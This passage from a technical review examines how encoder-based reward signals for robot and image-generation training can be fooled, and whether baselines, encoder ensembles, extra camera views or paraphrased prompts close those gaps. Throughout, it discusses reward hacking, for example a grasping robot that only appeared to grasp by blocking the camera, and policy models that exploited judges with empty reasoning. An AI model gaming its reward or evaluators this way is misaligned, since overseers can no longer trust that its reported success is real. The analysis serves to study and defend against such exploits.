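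A baseline can be a detection rate instead of a sentence or a picture. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) compares the score for an instruction with how often the model detects that instruction overall. If the model keeps detecting "climbing the ladder" while the agent is doing unrelated things, the reward for climbing the ladder shrinks. This helps when the encoder detects an instruction almost everywhere, a problem that a badly chosen baseline sentence would miss. It would do less against a false goal state that triggers the detector only when the agent deliberately produces it. The method also makes false negatives more likely, because real successes on an over-detected instruction lose reward too.

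### Reward-Zero and the first frame

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use the first camera image of each attempt as the baseline, which saves writing a second sentence. The score of a state is

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,(s\cdot g) - 0.3\,(s\cdot s_0),$$

where $g$ is the embedding of the goal text and $s_0$ that of the first image. The second term penalises a state for still looking like the start.

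Before training any robot, they tested the score on six recorded attempts at five simulated tasks, using four frames from each attempt, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% of completion. The score rose on 13 of the 18 steps from one frame to the next. The last frame scored higher than the first in all six attempts, but the score rose at every step in only two. It worked best when the task changed much of the picture, as when a drawer opened. In the peg-insertion task, the peg was about 7 pixels long in CLIP's input, small enough to fit inside one of the 32-pixel squares that CLIP divides an image into.

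They compared this with a slower method, in which a vision-language model captions each frame and a text encoder compares the caption with the goal. The outcome depended heavily on the instructions to the captioning model.

| Method | Steps on which the score rose (of 18) | First-to-last rises (of 6) | Attempts rising throughout (of 6) | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with first-frame penalty | 13 | 6 | 2 | about 5 ms |
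| Captions describing progress towards the goal | 12 | 5 | 2 | about 2 s |
| Captions describing the scene, goal withheld | 12 | 6 | 1 | about 2 s |
| Captions listing only visibly completed actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 2 s |

The captioning model sometimes described progress that hadn't happened, such as a peg being partially inserted when it was lying on the table. The last prompt failed for the opposite reason, because it gave the model the phrase "No actions completed" for doubtful cases and the model used it for every frame. Zhang and colleagues conclude that CLIP outperforms captioning. The difference in speed supports this much more convincingly than the difference in accuracy, where CLIP leads the better prompts by only one step out of 18.

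These figures don't show whether the first-frame penalty helps, because the comparison has no row for CLIP without it. The perfect result on first-to-last rises is also less impressive than it looks, because a score based only on difference from the first frame, without the goal text, would achieve it whenever the last frame looked noticeably different. The first frame has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, so the penalty is largest there and shrinks for any frame that looks different. Every frame also came from a successful attempt, so the benchmark contains no false goal states and can't test whether the score wrongly rewards them.

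A robot that is free to explore could exploit the penalty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the mug starts on the table, where the image has a similarity of 0.27 to the goal text and, necessarily, 1.00 to the first frame. The score is −0.111. Putting the mug on the shelf raises the text similarity to 0.30 and lowers the similarity to the first frame to 0.92, for a score of −0.066. If the robot instead swings its arm across the lens, the text similarity drops to 0.24, but the similarity to the first frame falls to 0.70, and the score is −0.042, the highest of the three. Under the formula, losing 0.01 of similarity to the first frame raises the score as much as gaining about 0.004 of similarity to the goal text. Small objects make the problem worse, since moving a mug changes far fewer pixels than moving an arm.

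With a baseline sentence, an irrelevant change raises the reward only if it lowers the similarity to the baseline more than the similarity to the goal. With the first frame as the baseline, every visible change adds some reward, which the goal term has to outweigh. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that moving back towards the starting view gets less reward, and accept this because they expect episodes always to progress forward from the initial state. That holds for their recorded successes, but a learner that is still exploring moves in all directions, and some tasks should end with the arm back in its resting place and most of the scene looking as it did at the start.

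Their training experiments don't settle how serious this is, because the language-based score was added to hand-made rewards for progress on each task. In the main example, a four-legged robot learned to walk to a target faster and succeeded more often with the added score than with the hand-made rewards alone. A robot that merely changed the view would have missed the hand-made reward for approaching the target. Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of one component, a bonus for nearing completion. Their default of 0.1 gave the best results overall, and halving or doubling it gave worse ones. They attribute this to the balance between exploration and stable learning, and did not check whether the robots with the larger bonus had begun to seek out misleading views.

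## Do several encoders together close the gaps of one?

Projection changes how a program uses an encoder's output, but it can't correct an embedding that misrepresents the scene. An encoder ensemble computes a score from each of several encoders, such as CLIP and DINO, and combines the scores into a single reward. If CLIP overrates a mug held up to the camera and DINO doesn't, the combined reward may rank that state below one where the mug is on the shelf. This works only if the encoders make different mistakes, and it also depends on the rule that combines their scores.

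### Combining rules

The usual rules come from work on language models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three. If $R_1(s), \dots, R_k(s)$ are the scores of state $s$, the rules are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

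The third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

These rules only make sense if the scores share a common scale. Suppose that in one kitchen, CLIP's cosine to the goal sentence runs from 0.20 to 0.35, while DINO's cosine to a goal photograph runs from 0.60 to 1. The minimum is then always the CLIP score, so DINO has no effect on it. DINO's wider range gives it most of the influence on the mean. The variance penalty counts the constant gap between the two ranges as disagreement.

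A simple correction is to score a set of ordinary images with each encoder, then subtract that encoder's average from its scores and divide by its standard deviation. This has to be repeated for each goal, since the averages can change with the goal. Dividing also magnifies noise when an encoder barely responds to the task, because its standard deviation is then small.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) faced a version of this problem in *Helping or Herding?*. Their reward models learned from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. All of a model's scores for a prompt could therefore shift by any constant without affecting its training, which makes the minimum or median across models meaningless. To address this, they added a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

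The table below shows how the rules treat four states. The scores are invented and are in standard deviations above an ordinary image. The penalty uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

| State | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug upright on the upper shelf | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.76 |
| Mug held up to the camera | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.10 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
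| Mug on the lower shelf | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Mug on its side on the upper shelf | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

Encoder A scores the mug held up to the camera far too high, and the mean ranks that state first because one large error outweighs two low scores. The minimum and the penalty both rank it last.

However, the minimum removes one false goal state and introduces another that the mean had excluded. Encoder C scores the upright mug too low, perhaps because the handle points a different way from the one in the goal photograph, so the minimum ranks the mug on the lower shelf above it. Coste and colleagues argue that the minimum prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member of the ensemble doesn't overestimate the true reward. In that case the minimum keeps the score of a false goal state down, but a learner compares states, and the minimum can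 lower the score of a true success even further.

The penalty does better in this example because any $\lambda$ between about 0.12 and 3.4 ranks the upright mug above both the held-up mug and the one on the lower shelf. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance. With two encoders, subtracting one standard deviation gives the minimum.

None of the rules helps with the mug on its side, because all three encoders score it highly and there is no disagreement to penalise. The rules also cannot distinguish between two states that produce the same camera image.

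### Changes that every encoder misses

Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, give a geometric reason to expect more encoders to help. An encoder $f$ maps an image $I$ of $D$ pixel values to an embedding of $d$ numbers, with $d$ smaller than $D$. A tiny change $v$ to the image changes the embedding by approximately $Df(I)\,v$, where $Df(I)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of the encoder's partial derivatives. If $Df(I)\,v = 0$, the embedding and the reward stay the same to first order. Such changes form the Jacobian's null space, which has at least $D - d$ dimensions.

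If we add the rewards from several encoders, a change that lies in all of their null spaces leaves the sum the same to first order. Tighkhorshid and colleagues therefore describe the invariances of the sum as the intersection of the null spaces. Adding another encoder can shrink this intersection but cannot enlarge it.

The intersection is still very large. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If four encoders output 1,000 numbers each, at least 782,432 dimensions remain, or 99.5% of the total. But a robot can't adjust pixels one by one, so this count is little help in predicting which false goal states the robot can reach.

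Applying the argument to a summed reward raises a more serious problem, because changes in the encoders' scores can cancel. If a change raises CLIP's score by 0.02 and lowers DINO's by 0.02, it lies in neither null space, yet the sum stays the same. A summed reward therefore has many more invariances than the encoders have in common. The intersection of the null spaces describes what remains if the program keeps the embeddings separate and requires each to stay the same.

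With a goal image, summing does impose that requirement at the maximum score. Each cosine can be at most 1, so the sum reaches its maximum only if the current image matches the goal perfectly under every encoder. A robot will rarely reach that score, because the light and background won't match the photograph exactly. With a goal sentence, the maximum is unknown. The argument also concerns tiny changes, and moving a mug to another shelf is a large one.

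### ReDiF's experiments

Diffusion models generate images slowly because they remove noise in many small steps. In ReDiF, Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained a "student" copy of a diffusion model to work in 8 steps instead of 256, or 5 instead of 50. The student earned reward when its final image resembled the one that the original "teacher" model made from the same noise. They measured resemblance with CLIP, DINOv3, the Perception Encoder (PE) and LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual distance between images. They weighted the four measures equally, but a measure that varies much more than the others could still have more influence on the reward.

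They judged the results by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. The table shows selected results, with standard deviations across training runs.

| Reward | FID, 64-pixel images | FID, 512-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 27.42 ± 0.84 |
| DINOv3 | 33.11 ± 9.95 | 27.40 ± 0.91 |
| CLIP + DINOv3 | 20.12 ± 1.91 | 27.61 ± 0.82 |
| CLIP + PE | 20.75 ± 0.12 | 27.72 ± 0.73 |
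| CLIP + LPIPS | 23.21 ± 0.79 | 27.48 ± 0.68 |
| CLIP + DINOv3 + PE | 19.42 ± 2.05 | 27.01 ± 0.90 |
| All four | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 26.36 ± 0.78 |
| Pixel-by-pixel error, no encoder | 20.55 ± 3.05 | 29.80 ± 1.12 |

The full combination has the best average for both image sizes, but on the small images its lead over CLIP alone is far smaller than the variation between runs. Adding any single encoder to CLIP made the average worse at both sizes, though only slightly on the large images. The results for these pairs suggest that fewer shared invariances don't always mean a better reward.

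The figures also provide little evidence about resistance to exploitation. Tighkhorshid and colleagues chose how long to train by checking FID on separate images, because the reward stays high or keeps rising after quality stops improving. When they extended one run from 20 to 50 epochs, the images held up for a few epochs and then deteriorated, with structured artefacts by epoch 35 that the reward did not penalise. They don't name the reward when describing this run, so it is unclear whether four encoders would delay the decline longer than one. They call reward hacking the central limitation of their method and say that using several encoders reduces it only partly.

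An ensemble may help more when the optimiser finds an encoder's weaknesses more precisely, based on one comparison. Students were trained either with reinforcement learning or by following the encoders' gradients directly, which finds those weaknesses more precisely. With direct gradients, using four encoders instead of CLIP alone improved FID by 1.96 on the small images and 2.26 on the large ones, compared with 0.24 and 1.06 under reinforcement learning. But the four-encoder students on the small images also covered less of the variety in real images, with a coverage score of 0.68 instead of 0.80.

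### How much does averaging reduce a shared error?

Call the difference between an encoder's score for a state and the score that the state deserves its error. Suppose each of $k$ encoders has error variance $v$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\big[kv + k(k-1)rv\big] = v\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $rv$, not zero. The next table gives the standard deviation of the average error as a fraction of one encoder's.

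| Correlation $r$ | 2 encoders | 5 encoders | 20 encoders | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a correlation of 0.6, five encoders reduce the standard deviation only to 0.82 of its original value, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.77.

These figures describe a typical state, but an optimiser searches for the state with the most favourable error. If errors are normally distributed and independent across states, the largest error among 1,000 states scored by one encoder is about as large as the largest among 14,000 states scored by five encoders with $r = 0.6$. With an unlimited number of encoders, the 14,000 rises only to about 42,000. The assumptions are crude, but they suggest that an ensemble of this kind lengthens the search but doesn't prevent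 it from succeeding.

The errors that remain are also harder to detect. With five encoders and $r = 0.6$, shared error makes up 88% of the remaining error variance (0.6 / 0.68). The false goal states that still score highly after averaging will therefore tend to be ones that all the encoders overrate, and a disagreement penalty has little effect on those.

Encoders probably share errors because many learn from similar collections of internet photographs, which show plenty of mugs on shelves but few robot grippers holding mugs in front of shelves. Different training methods can also make encoders insensitive to the same details, such as an object's position. Captions rarely mention which shelf a mug is on, so training on them does little to make CLIP represent it. DINO trains on different crops of the same image, which may make it less sensitive to exact positions.

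Low resolution is another source of shared error. Encoders often shrink the camera image to a few hundred pixels on each side. If that removes the thin gap between a hovering mug and the shelf, every encoder works from the same picture whether the mug is hovering above the shelf or resting on it, so adding more encoders can't help.

The correlation may therefore be low for errors caused by lighting and close to 1 for errors about small gaps. The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, and no one seems to have published a measurement of this correlation for encoders that score robot images.

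### Mixed rewards in text-to-image training

Text-to-image training offers some evidence that visual rewards share errors. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, with several rewards. HPS is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences between images. Grounding DINO is an object detector, not one of Meta's DINO encoders. ORM is a fine-tuned multimodal language model used to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The researchers trained Janus-Pro on each of these rewards alone, on HPS with Grounding DINO, and on the mixture from an earlier system, T2I-R1, which combines all three with a visual question-answering model.

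Used alone, HPS led to oversaturated colours, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes built around the named objects. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made the gains steadier, but the images remained oversaturated because training still favoured HPS. All three single rewards and the pair also produced distorted or merged objects and duplicated limbs.

To see why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one with such artefacts and one without, and checked which image each reward scored higher. With ties counted as half, eight existing rewards scored the clean image higher between 39% and 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and ORM did so in 149, and averaging can't recover a difference that the individual scores barely reflect.

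They then built ArtifactReward, a vision-language model with a prompt tuned to look for artefacts, and added it to the mixtures. The next table gives realism scores for two sizes of Janus-Pro, with GPT-4o as the automated judge.

| Training reward | Realism, smaller model | Realism, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.355 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 |
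| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 |
| T2I-R1 mixture | 0.495 | 0.593 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.647 |

The larger model became less realistic when trained on HPS or Grounding DINO alone, but more realistic when trained on both. Expanding the pair to the T2I-R1 mixture, which adds two rewards that mostly don't respond to artefacts, raised realism by only another 0.01 to 0.02. ArtifactReward does respond to them, and adding it to the pair raised realism by 0.08 to 0.10, but someone first had to notice the artefacts and collect examples.

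This is not quite a test of an encoder ensemble, because the rewards measure different things, such as visual appeal and the presence of objects. Disagreement between them doesn't necessarily mean one is wrong. Hong and colleagues also describe plain mixtures, without a minimum or a disagreement penalty. Their results are most relevant when every member fails to detect the same fault, which none of the three rules can fix.

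### Earlier evidence from language models

Researchers have tested ensembles of reward models more thoroughly on language models. A reward model here is a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and trained five small ones, differing only in their random seeds, to reproduce its predictions.

They first generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and chose the one with the highest combined score. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, using the mean eventually led to worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. When they instead trained the language model by reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the initial model, with a weight of 0.01, stopped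 it. With a single reward model, the same penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. So even when an ensemble isn't sufficient by itself, it can allow a much weaker penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each one into five reward models. On ordinary data, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate. But two reward models built from different language models chose different answers more than half the time when picking the best of 16.

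Ensembles worked better when their members did not share their initial training. In one summarisation test, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's answers 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their initial training and 90% for one whose members did not. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, while taking the minimum did worse overall, unlike in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiment.

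Even the more varied ensembles had exploitable errors. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the human preference data, but about half of the trained language model's answers. Summaries doubled in length under a reward for quality, and left out numbers under a reward for factual accuracy. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so their agreement gives false confidence.

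Much of the later work tries to reduce the memory and computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network but have separate output layers, others that add small trainable adapters to a common network, and a method that averages the weights of several models into one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead of several. But sharing a network may make the members' errors more alike. In one comparison that *UMM-RM* cites, ensembles with adapters resisted reward hacking better than those with separate output layers.

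CLIP and DINO differ in more than their random seeds, so their errors may be less correlated than those of Eisenstein's reward models. But a more recent experiment gives reason not to rely on this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics and asked four models from different families whether each answer was correct. The reward was the average logarithm of the probability that each assigned to "Yes". This is stricter than a plain average, because a probability near zero from one model sharply lowers the reward. Accuracy still eventually fell while the reward kept rising, as the trained model found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the four accepted.

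Showing the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse. The nearest equivalent for a robot would be measuring the mug's real position in one attempt out of a hundred. That might help more than adding a fifth encoder, but it would put the true reward back into training, and the result may not hold for robots.

### Perceptual metrics and visual-goal agents

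Some measures of image similarity use ensembles too, though not always of different encoders. *E-LPIPS* (2019) applies the same random combination of simple transformations to both images and computes their LPIPS distance. Averaged over many random choices $T$, the distance is

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x), T(y))\big].$$

This helps against small pixel patterns that disappear when the image changes slightly, but a mug held up to the camera still looks much the same after a slight shift or change of size. *R-LPIPS* (2023) instead trains a single metric to be more robust. DreamSim (2023), another perceptual metric, is closer to an encoder ensemble. It combines features from CLIP-type and DINO encoders and tunes them on human judgements of similarity.

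Robot experiments tend to use one encoder at a time rather than combine several. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* compared rewards from CLIP and R3M, a representation made for robotics, and found R3M more consistent, but it did not combine them. Rocamonde and colleagues tested four sizes of CLIP separately. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, published in September 2026, takes its reward from the single encoder that the robot's policy already uses.

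There seems to be no published experiment that trains a visual-goal agent only on the combined score of several encoders and then measures true success, although a small one could easily go unnoticed. The closest evidence, from Luo and colleagues' robot experiments, is indirect and unfavourable. Training on Robometer and training on LIV each made wrong-object failures more frequent in some runs, so the two rewards may share an error that averaging them would not remove. A direct test would be to train new policies against each encoder and against the ensemble, then compare the false goal states the policies find.

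## Do extra camera views and extra prompts rule out false goal states?

Every encoder in an ensemble receives the same camera image, so the ensemble can't make up for anything missing from it. A second camera can supply missing information because it captures different parts of the scene. Extra prompts are easier to add, but they only give the encoder more sentences to compare with the same image.

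### What one camera leaves out

In the standard pinhole model, a camera maps a point in the scene to the image coordinates

$$u = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad v = \frac{fY}{Z},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the point's sideways and vertical distances from the camera's axis, $Z$ is its distance in front of the lens and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ together leaves $u$ and $v$ the same. All the points on a straight line through the lens therefore land on one pixel, and no encoder can work out from that pixel which point the camera saw.

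An object's apparent size and shadow usually give some evidence of its depth, but that evidence can be faint. Suppose a mug 8 cm wide stands 1 m away on the axis of a camera with $f = 250$. It appears 20 pixels wide. Moving it 10 cm to the side shifts it by 25 pixels, while moving it 10 cm further back makes it less than 2 pixels narrower. A very good encoder could detect that change, but a typical one may barely respond. If the gripper hides the gap between itself and the mug, even a very good encoder can't detect the gap.

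In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but according to OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, it placed its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges were people, so a better judge of images would probably not have helped much. Once the problem had been noticed, the researchers solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate from the single view.

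### Two views and how to combine them

Suppose a robot has to touch a small target, and the front image shows the gripper on it. The gripper could be anywhere on the line from the front camera through the target. If an image from the side also shows the gripper on the target, the gripper must be on the side camera's line too. The two lines cross only at the target, so the gripper must be there.

Real images locate the gripper only approximately, so the angle between the cameras matters. If each image places the gripper within 1 cm of that camera's line of sight to the target, the possible positions in the plane containing both lines form a diamond around the target. Its farthest corners are $1/\sin(\theta/2)$ cm from the target, where $\theta$ is the angle between the lines. That distance is 1.4 cm at 90 degrees, 3.9 cm at 30 degrees and 11.5 cm at 10 degrees, so a second camera mounted close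 to the first adds little.

The argument also assumes that the reward requires the gripper to look right in both images. Suppose a false goal state scores 1.0 from the front and 0.2 from the side, while a true success scores 0.7 from the front and 0.4 from the side, where the arm hides part of the target. Averaging the two views ranks the false goal state above the success (0.6 to 0.55), while taking the minimum ranks the success higher (0.4 to 0.2).

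Averaging the scores from both views can still work if the true goal scores well in each. A robot stuck on the front camera's line of sight can move along it towards the target. This leaves the front score unchanged and raises the side score, so the average keeps rising until the robot reaches the target. Averaging can fail when the true goal gets only a middling score in one view or is hard to reach.

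Taking the minimum can instead underrate a true success. If the arm completely blocks the side camera, that camera's score collapses and the reward falls too. As with encoders, the minimum needs scores on a common scale, and *MARVL* (2026) describes rewards of this kind as highly sensitive to camera perspective. With goal images, each camera needs its own photograph of the goal, whereas one sentence can serve all the cameras.

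*RMTL* (2026), a method for teaching a robot to grasp, combines scores from several cameras. It reports less noise from occlusion and a smoother training signal than any single view gave. A smoother signal is easier to learn from, but it can still be highest in a state that isn't the goal.

### The Stanford reaching experiment

A 2025 student project at Stanford tested a second view more directly. In simulation, a robot arm had to bring its gripper to a red sphere, a task the students chose partly because it resembled the 2017 grasping case. Gemma-3, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, took a rendered image as input and returned a number, which replaced the environment's reward.

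Before training anything, the students compared Gemma's scores with the gripper's true closeness to the sphere. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and sphere lay in a plane parallel to the image, −0.2 when they lay along the camera's axis, and 0.1 at random positions. The correlation at random positions is lower than one would expect if the scorer's only fault were ignoring depth, since two of the three directions remain visible.

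A policy was then trained on Gemma's scores and tested on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final gripper positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight. The gripper ended within 0.05 units of the sphere, the threshold for success, in only 7% of attempts.

To repair the reward, the students trained again with a front view in half of the parallel environments and a side view in the other half. Success rose to 41%, and the obvious line of final positions disappeared. The gripper ended within 0.12 units of the sphere in 95% of attempts, so more than half of all attempts were near misses. This pattern looks more like an imprecise reward than a new false goal state. The experiment tests the repair directly because the students trained against the repaired reward and used the true distance only for measurement.

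Each environment in this experiment had one camera, so no single score combined the two views. Across the environments, the policy in effect maximised the average score from the two views. This depends on the policy having no information about which camera is scoring it, because otherwise it could learn a separate trick for each.

The prompt for this task, printed in the project's appendix, helps explain the first result. Gemma had to estimate the distance between gripper and sphere in pixels. If the sphere wasn't visible, Gemma had to assume that it was behind the gripper and that the gripper was therefore probably close. A gripper held anywhere between the camera and the sphere satisfies both rules. The prompt therefore built the line-of-sight ambiguity into the reward, and the experiment can't show how well Gemma would have judged depth if prompted to.

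The evidence also comes from a single environment, where the reward was a grade written by a model rather than a cosine similarity. The students expected CLIP to have the same weakness but didn't test it on this task. In a separate grid-navigation task, CLIP scored the goal state highest but gave nearly identical scores to everything else, so a second view might have had little signal to add to. The write-up is a course report without peer review. Training took about 35 hours, which limited the number of runs, and the original success rate is 7% in the results but 0% in the discussion.

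### MVR and its four cameras

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the drawer experiments, used several views on a larger scale in *MVR* (Multi-View Video Reward Shaping). Their method films one attempt in nine, each time from one of four positions around the robot. ViCLIP, an encoder for video and text, compares 64-frame clips with a sentence such as "a humanoid robot running".

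MVR then trains a small network $f$ to estimate how relevant a state is to the task. The network takes the simulator's description of the state, such as joint angles, not an image, and learns from comparisons between attempts. Let $\psi$ and $\psi'$ be the ViCLIP scores for videos of two attempts, and let $\bar f$ and $\bar f'$ be the network's average outputs over those attempts. Training pulls $\sigma(\bar f - \bar f')$ towards $\sigma(\psi - \psi')$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a difference into a probability. A second training term makes the internal representations of two attempts similar when their videos are similar, which should reduce the effect of the camera angle.

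Since $f$ reads the state directly, it can give different values to two states that look the same from the front, if their side videos get different scores. However, an attempt doesn't have to look right from every side. The network learns roughly the average score across the cameras, so a state that looks excellent from one side and poor from another can still get a middling value.

The robot's reward adds this visual guidance to the environment's own task reward:

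$$r(s) = r_{\text{task}}(s) + w\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log \sigma(f(s) - f(s'))\big].$$

Here $w$ is the guidance weight, and $s'$ comes from a reference set of the ten sequences that have scored best on video so far. A false goal state that scores high enough on video can therefore become part of what the robot tries to match.

The formula doesn't quite bring the guidance to zero when the robot's behaviour matches the reference set, although the paper says the guidance approaches zero at that point and leaves the task reward to determine what the robot learns. When $f(s) = f(s')$, the guidance is $\log \tfrac12 \approx -0.69$. Its slope is still 0.5, compared with a maximum of 1, so the robot can still gain by outscoring the reference. In a task where a humanoid sits on a movable chair, the guidance at the end of successful attempts was about 23% of its early size. Because $f$ stays between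 −1 and 1, the guidance can't exceed 2.13 in size, so the final guidance was at most about 0.49 in size. The final states must on average have outscored the reference, since matching it would have left the guidance at 0.69 or more in size.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues also compared random views with each camera on its own. The table gives average returns out of 1,000, with standard deviations over three runs.

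| Task | 0° only | 90° only | 180° only | 270° only | Random view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 914 ± 33 | 929 ± 11 | 912 ± 27 | 931 ± 32 | 919 ± 29 |
| Run | 611 ± 294 | 651 ± 165 | 875 ± 6 | 568 ± 159 | 749 ± 57 |
| Slide (walk over slopes) | 560 ± 0 | 639 ± 131 | 647 ± 155 | 658 ± 206 | 735 ± 143 |
| Sit on a movable chair | 528 ± 177 | 659 ± 164 | 452 ± 211 | 724 ± 112 | 757 ± 109 |

The paper reports that going from one view to four raised the return by 98 points on running, 96 on sliding and 98 on sitting, compared with a single camera at 90°. Compared with the best single camera, random views gained only 77 points on sliding and 33 on sitting, both well within the variation between runs, and lost 126 on running. Here, using several views mainly protects against choosing a bad camera angle, because the best angle differs between tasks and isn't known beforehand.

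In another variant, the system filmed each attempt from all four sides and gave ViCLIP the videos joined together. This did worse than using one random view per attempt on all four tasks, although rendering and encoding took four times as much computation. The researchers suggest that joining the videos disrupts the continuity of fast movements.

These results can't show that the guidance resists exploitation, since the task reward was present throughout. Training on the visual guidance alone gave returns below 10 on all four tasks. The sitting task is encouraging because the visual guidance gave lower values to a robot perched on the chair's edge or leg, while the task reward gave those poses high values. But the paper doesn't show whether a single camera would have done the same.

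### Averaging paraphrases

"A mug on a shelf" and "a shelf with a mug standing on it" describe the same goal, but CLIP gives them different embeddings and therefore different rewards. A common remedy is to average over several paraphrases. If $s$ is the image's embedding and $g_1, \dots, g_K$ are the embeddings of $K$ prompts, all of length 1, the average score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} s\cdot g_k = s\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} g_k\Big).$$

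Averaging an image's cosine similarity over several prompts gives, up to a constant factor, its cosine similarity to one averaged goal vector. Averaging partly cancels differences in the prompts' wording but keeps whatever they have in common. If every prompt leaves out the requirement that the mug be upright, the averaged vector will lack it too.

A second camera adds a new image embedding, but a second prompt reuses the existing one. Two states with the same image embedding get the same score under every paraphrase of the prompt, so neither averaging the scores nor taking their minimum can separate the states.

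The choice of prompts also matters. *Aggregate-and-Adapt Natural Language Prompts for Downstream Generalization of CLIP* (2024) calls simple averaging of prompts widely used and warns that inaccurate prompts add noise, as when one describes a silver Jeep as red. Its method instead learns to blend the prompts that suit each image. That makes sense for classifying photographs, but a robot's reward shouldn't work this way, because the robot could change its own goal by producing images that favour the most lenient description.

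Rewording an instruction can change a model's grade for the same robot attempt from failing to passing. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models grade 2,390 recorded robot attempts from 1 to 5, using 21,673 paraphrased instructions. They counted how often a model gave the same attempt both a failing grade (1 or 2) and a passing grade (4 or 5), depending on the wording. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 did so for 17.8% of attempts when the paraphrases only substituted synonyms, and for 32.1% when the paraphrases turned an action into a description of the finished state, or the reverse.

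Jeung and colleagues then generated five further variants of each paraphrase and averaged the grades. This reduced contradictions and errors in all five models they tried, though some contradictions remained. Consistent grades can also be inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on only 5.1% of attempts in the synonym test, but its grades, already averaged over the paraphrases, were still about one point from the human grades. The benchmark uses fixed recordings and models that write grades, so it doesn't show which states a learner would find under an averaged cosine.

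One well-chosen prompt may work better than an average that includes poor ones. When Baumli and colleagues trained agents to open apps on an emulated phone, descriptive prompts such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" led to better true performance than "Open [TASK]". They suggest this is because CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe a picture rather than give an instruction.

Prompts can also divide a task into stages. *RMTL* uses separate prompts for approaching, aligning and grasping, because a single prompt for the finished grasp gave a nearly flat reward. Stages make the task easier to learn, but each prompt can have its own false goal states.

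### Negative descriptions

A paraphrase restates the goal, while a negative prompt describes something the image should not match. Baumli and colleagues apply a softmax over the goal and a list of negative prompts, and reward the agent when the goal's probability passes a threshold.

Each negative prompt adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, so it lowers the goal's probability for every image. If the threshold stays fixed, a new negative prompt can therefore remove states from the rewarded set but can't add any. This is an advantage over projection, which can raise the score of a bad state. However, a new negative prompt may also remove true successes.

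The next table uses invented similarities, a softmax temperature of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9. The first list of negatives contains "a mug on the floor" and "a mug on a table", and the second adds "a gripper holding a mug".

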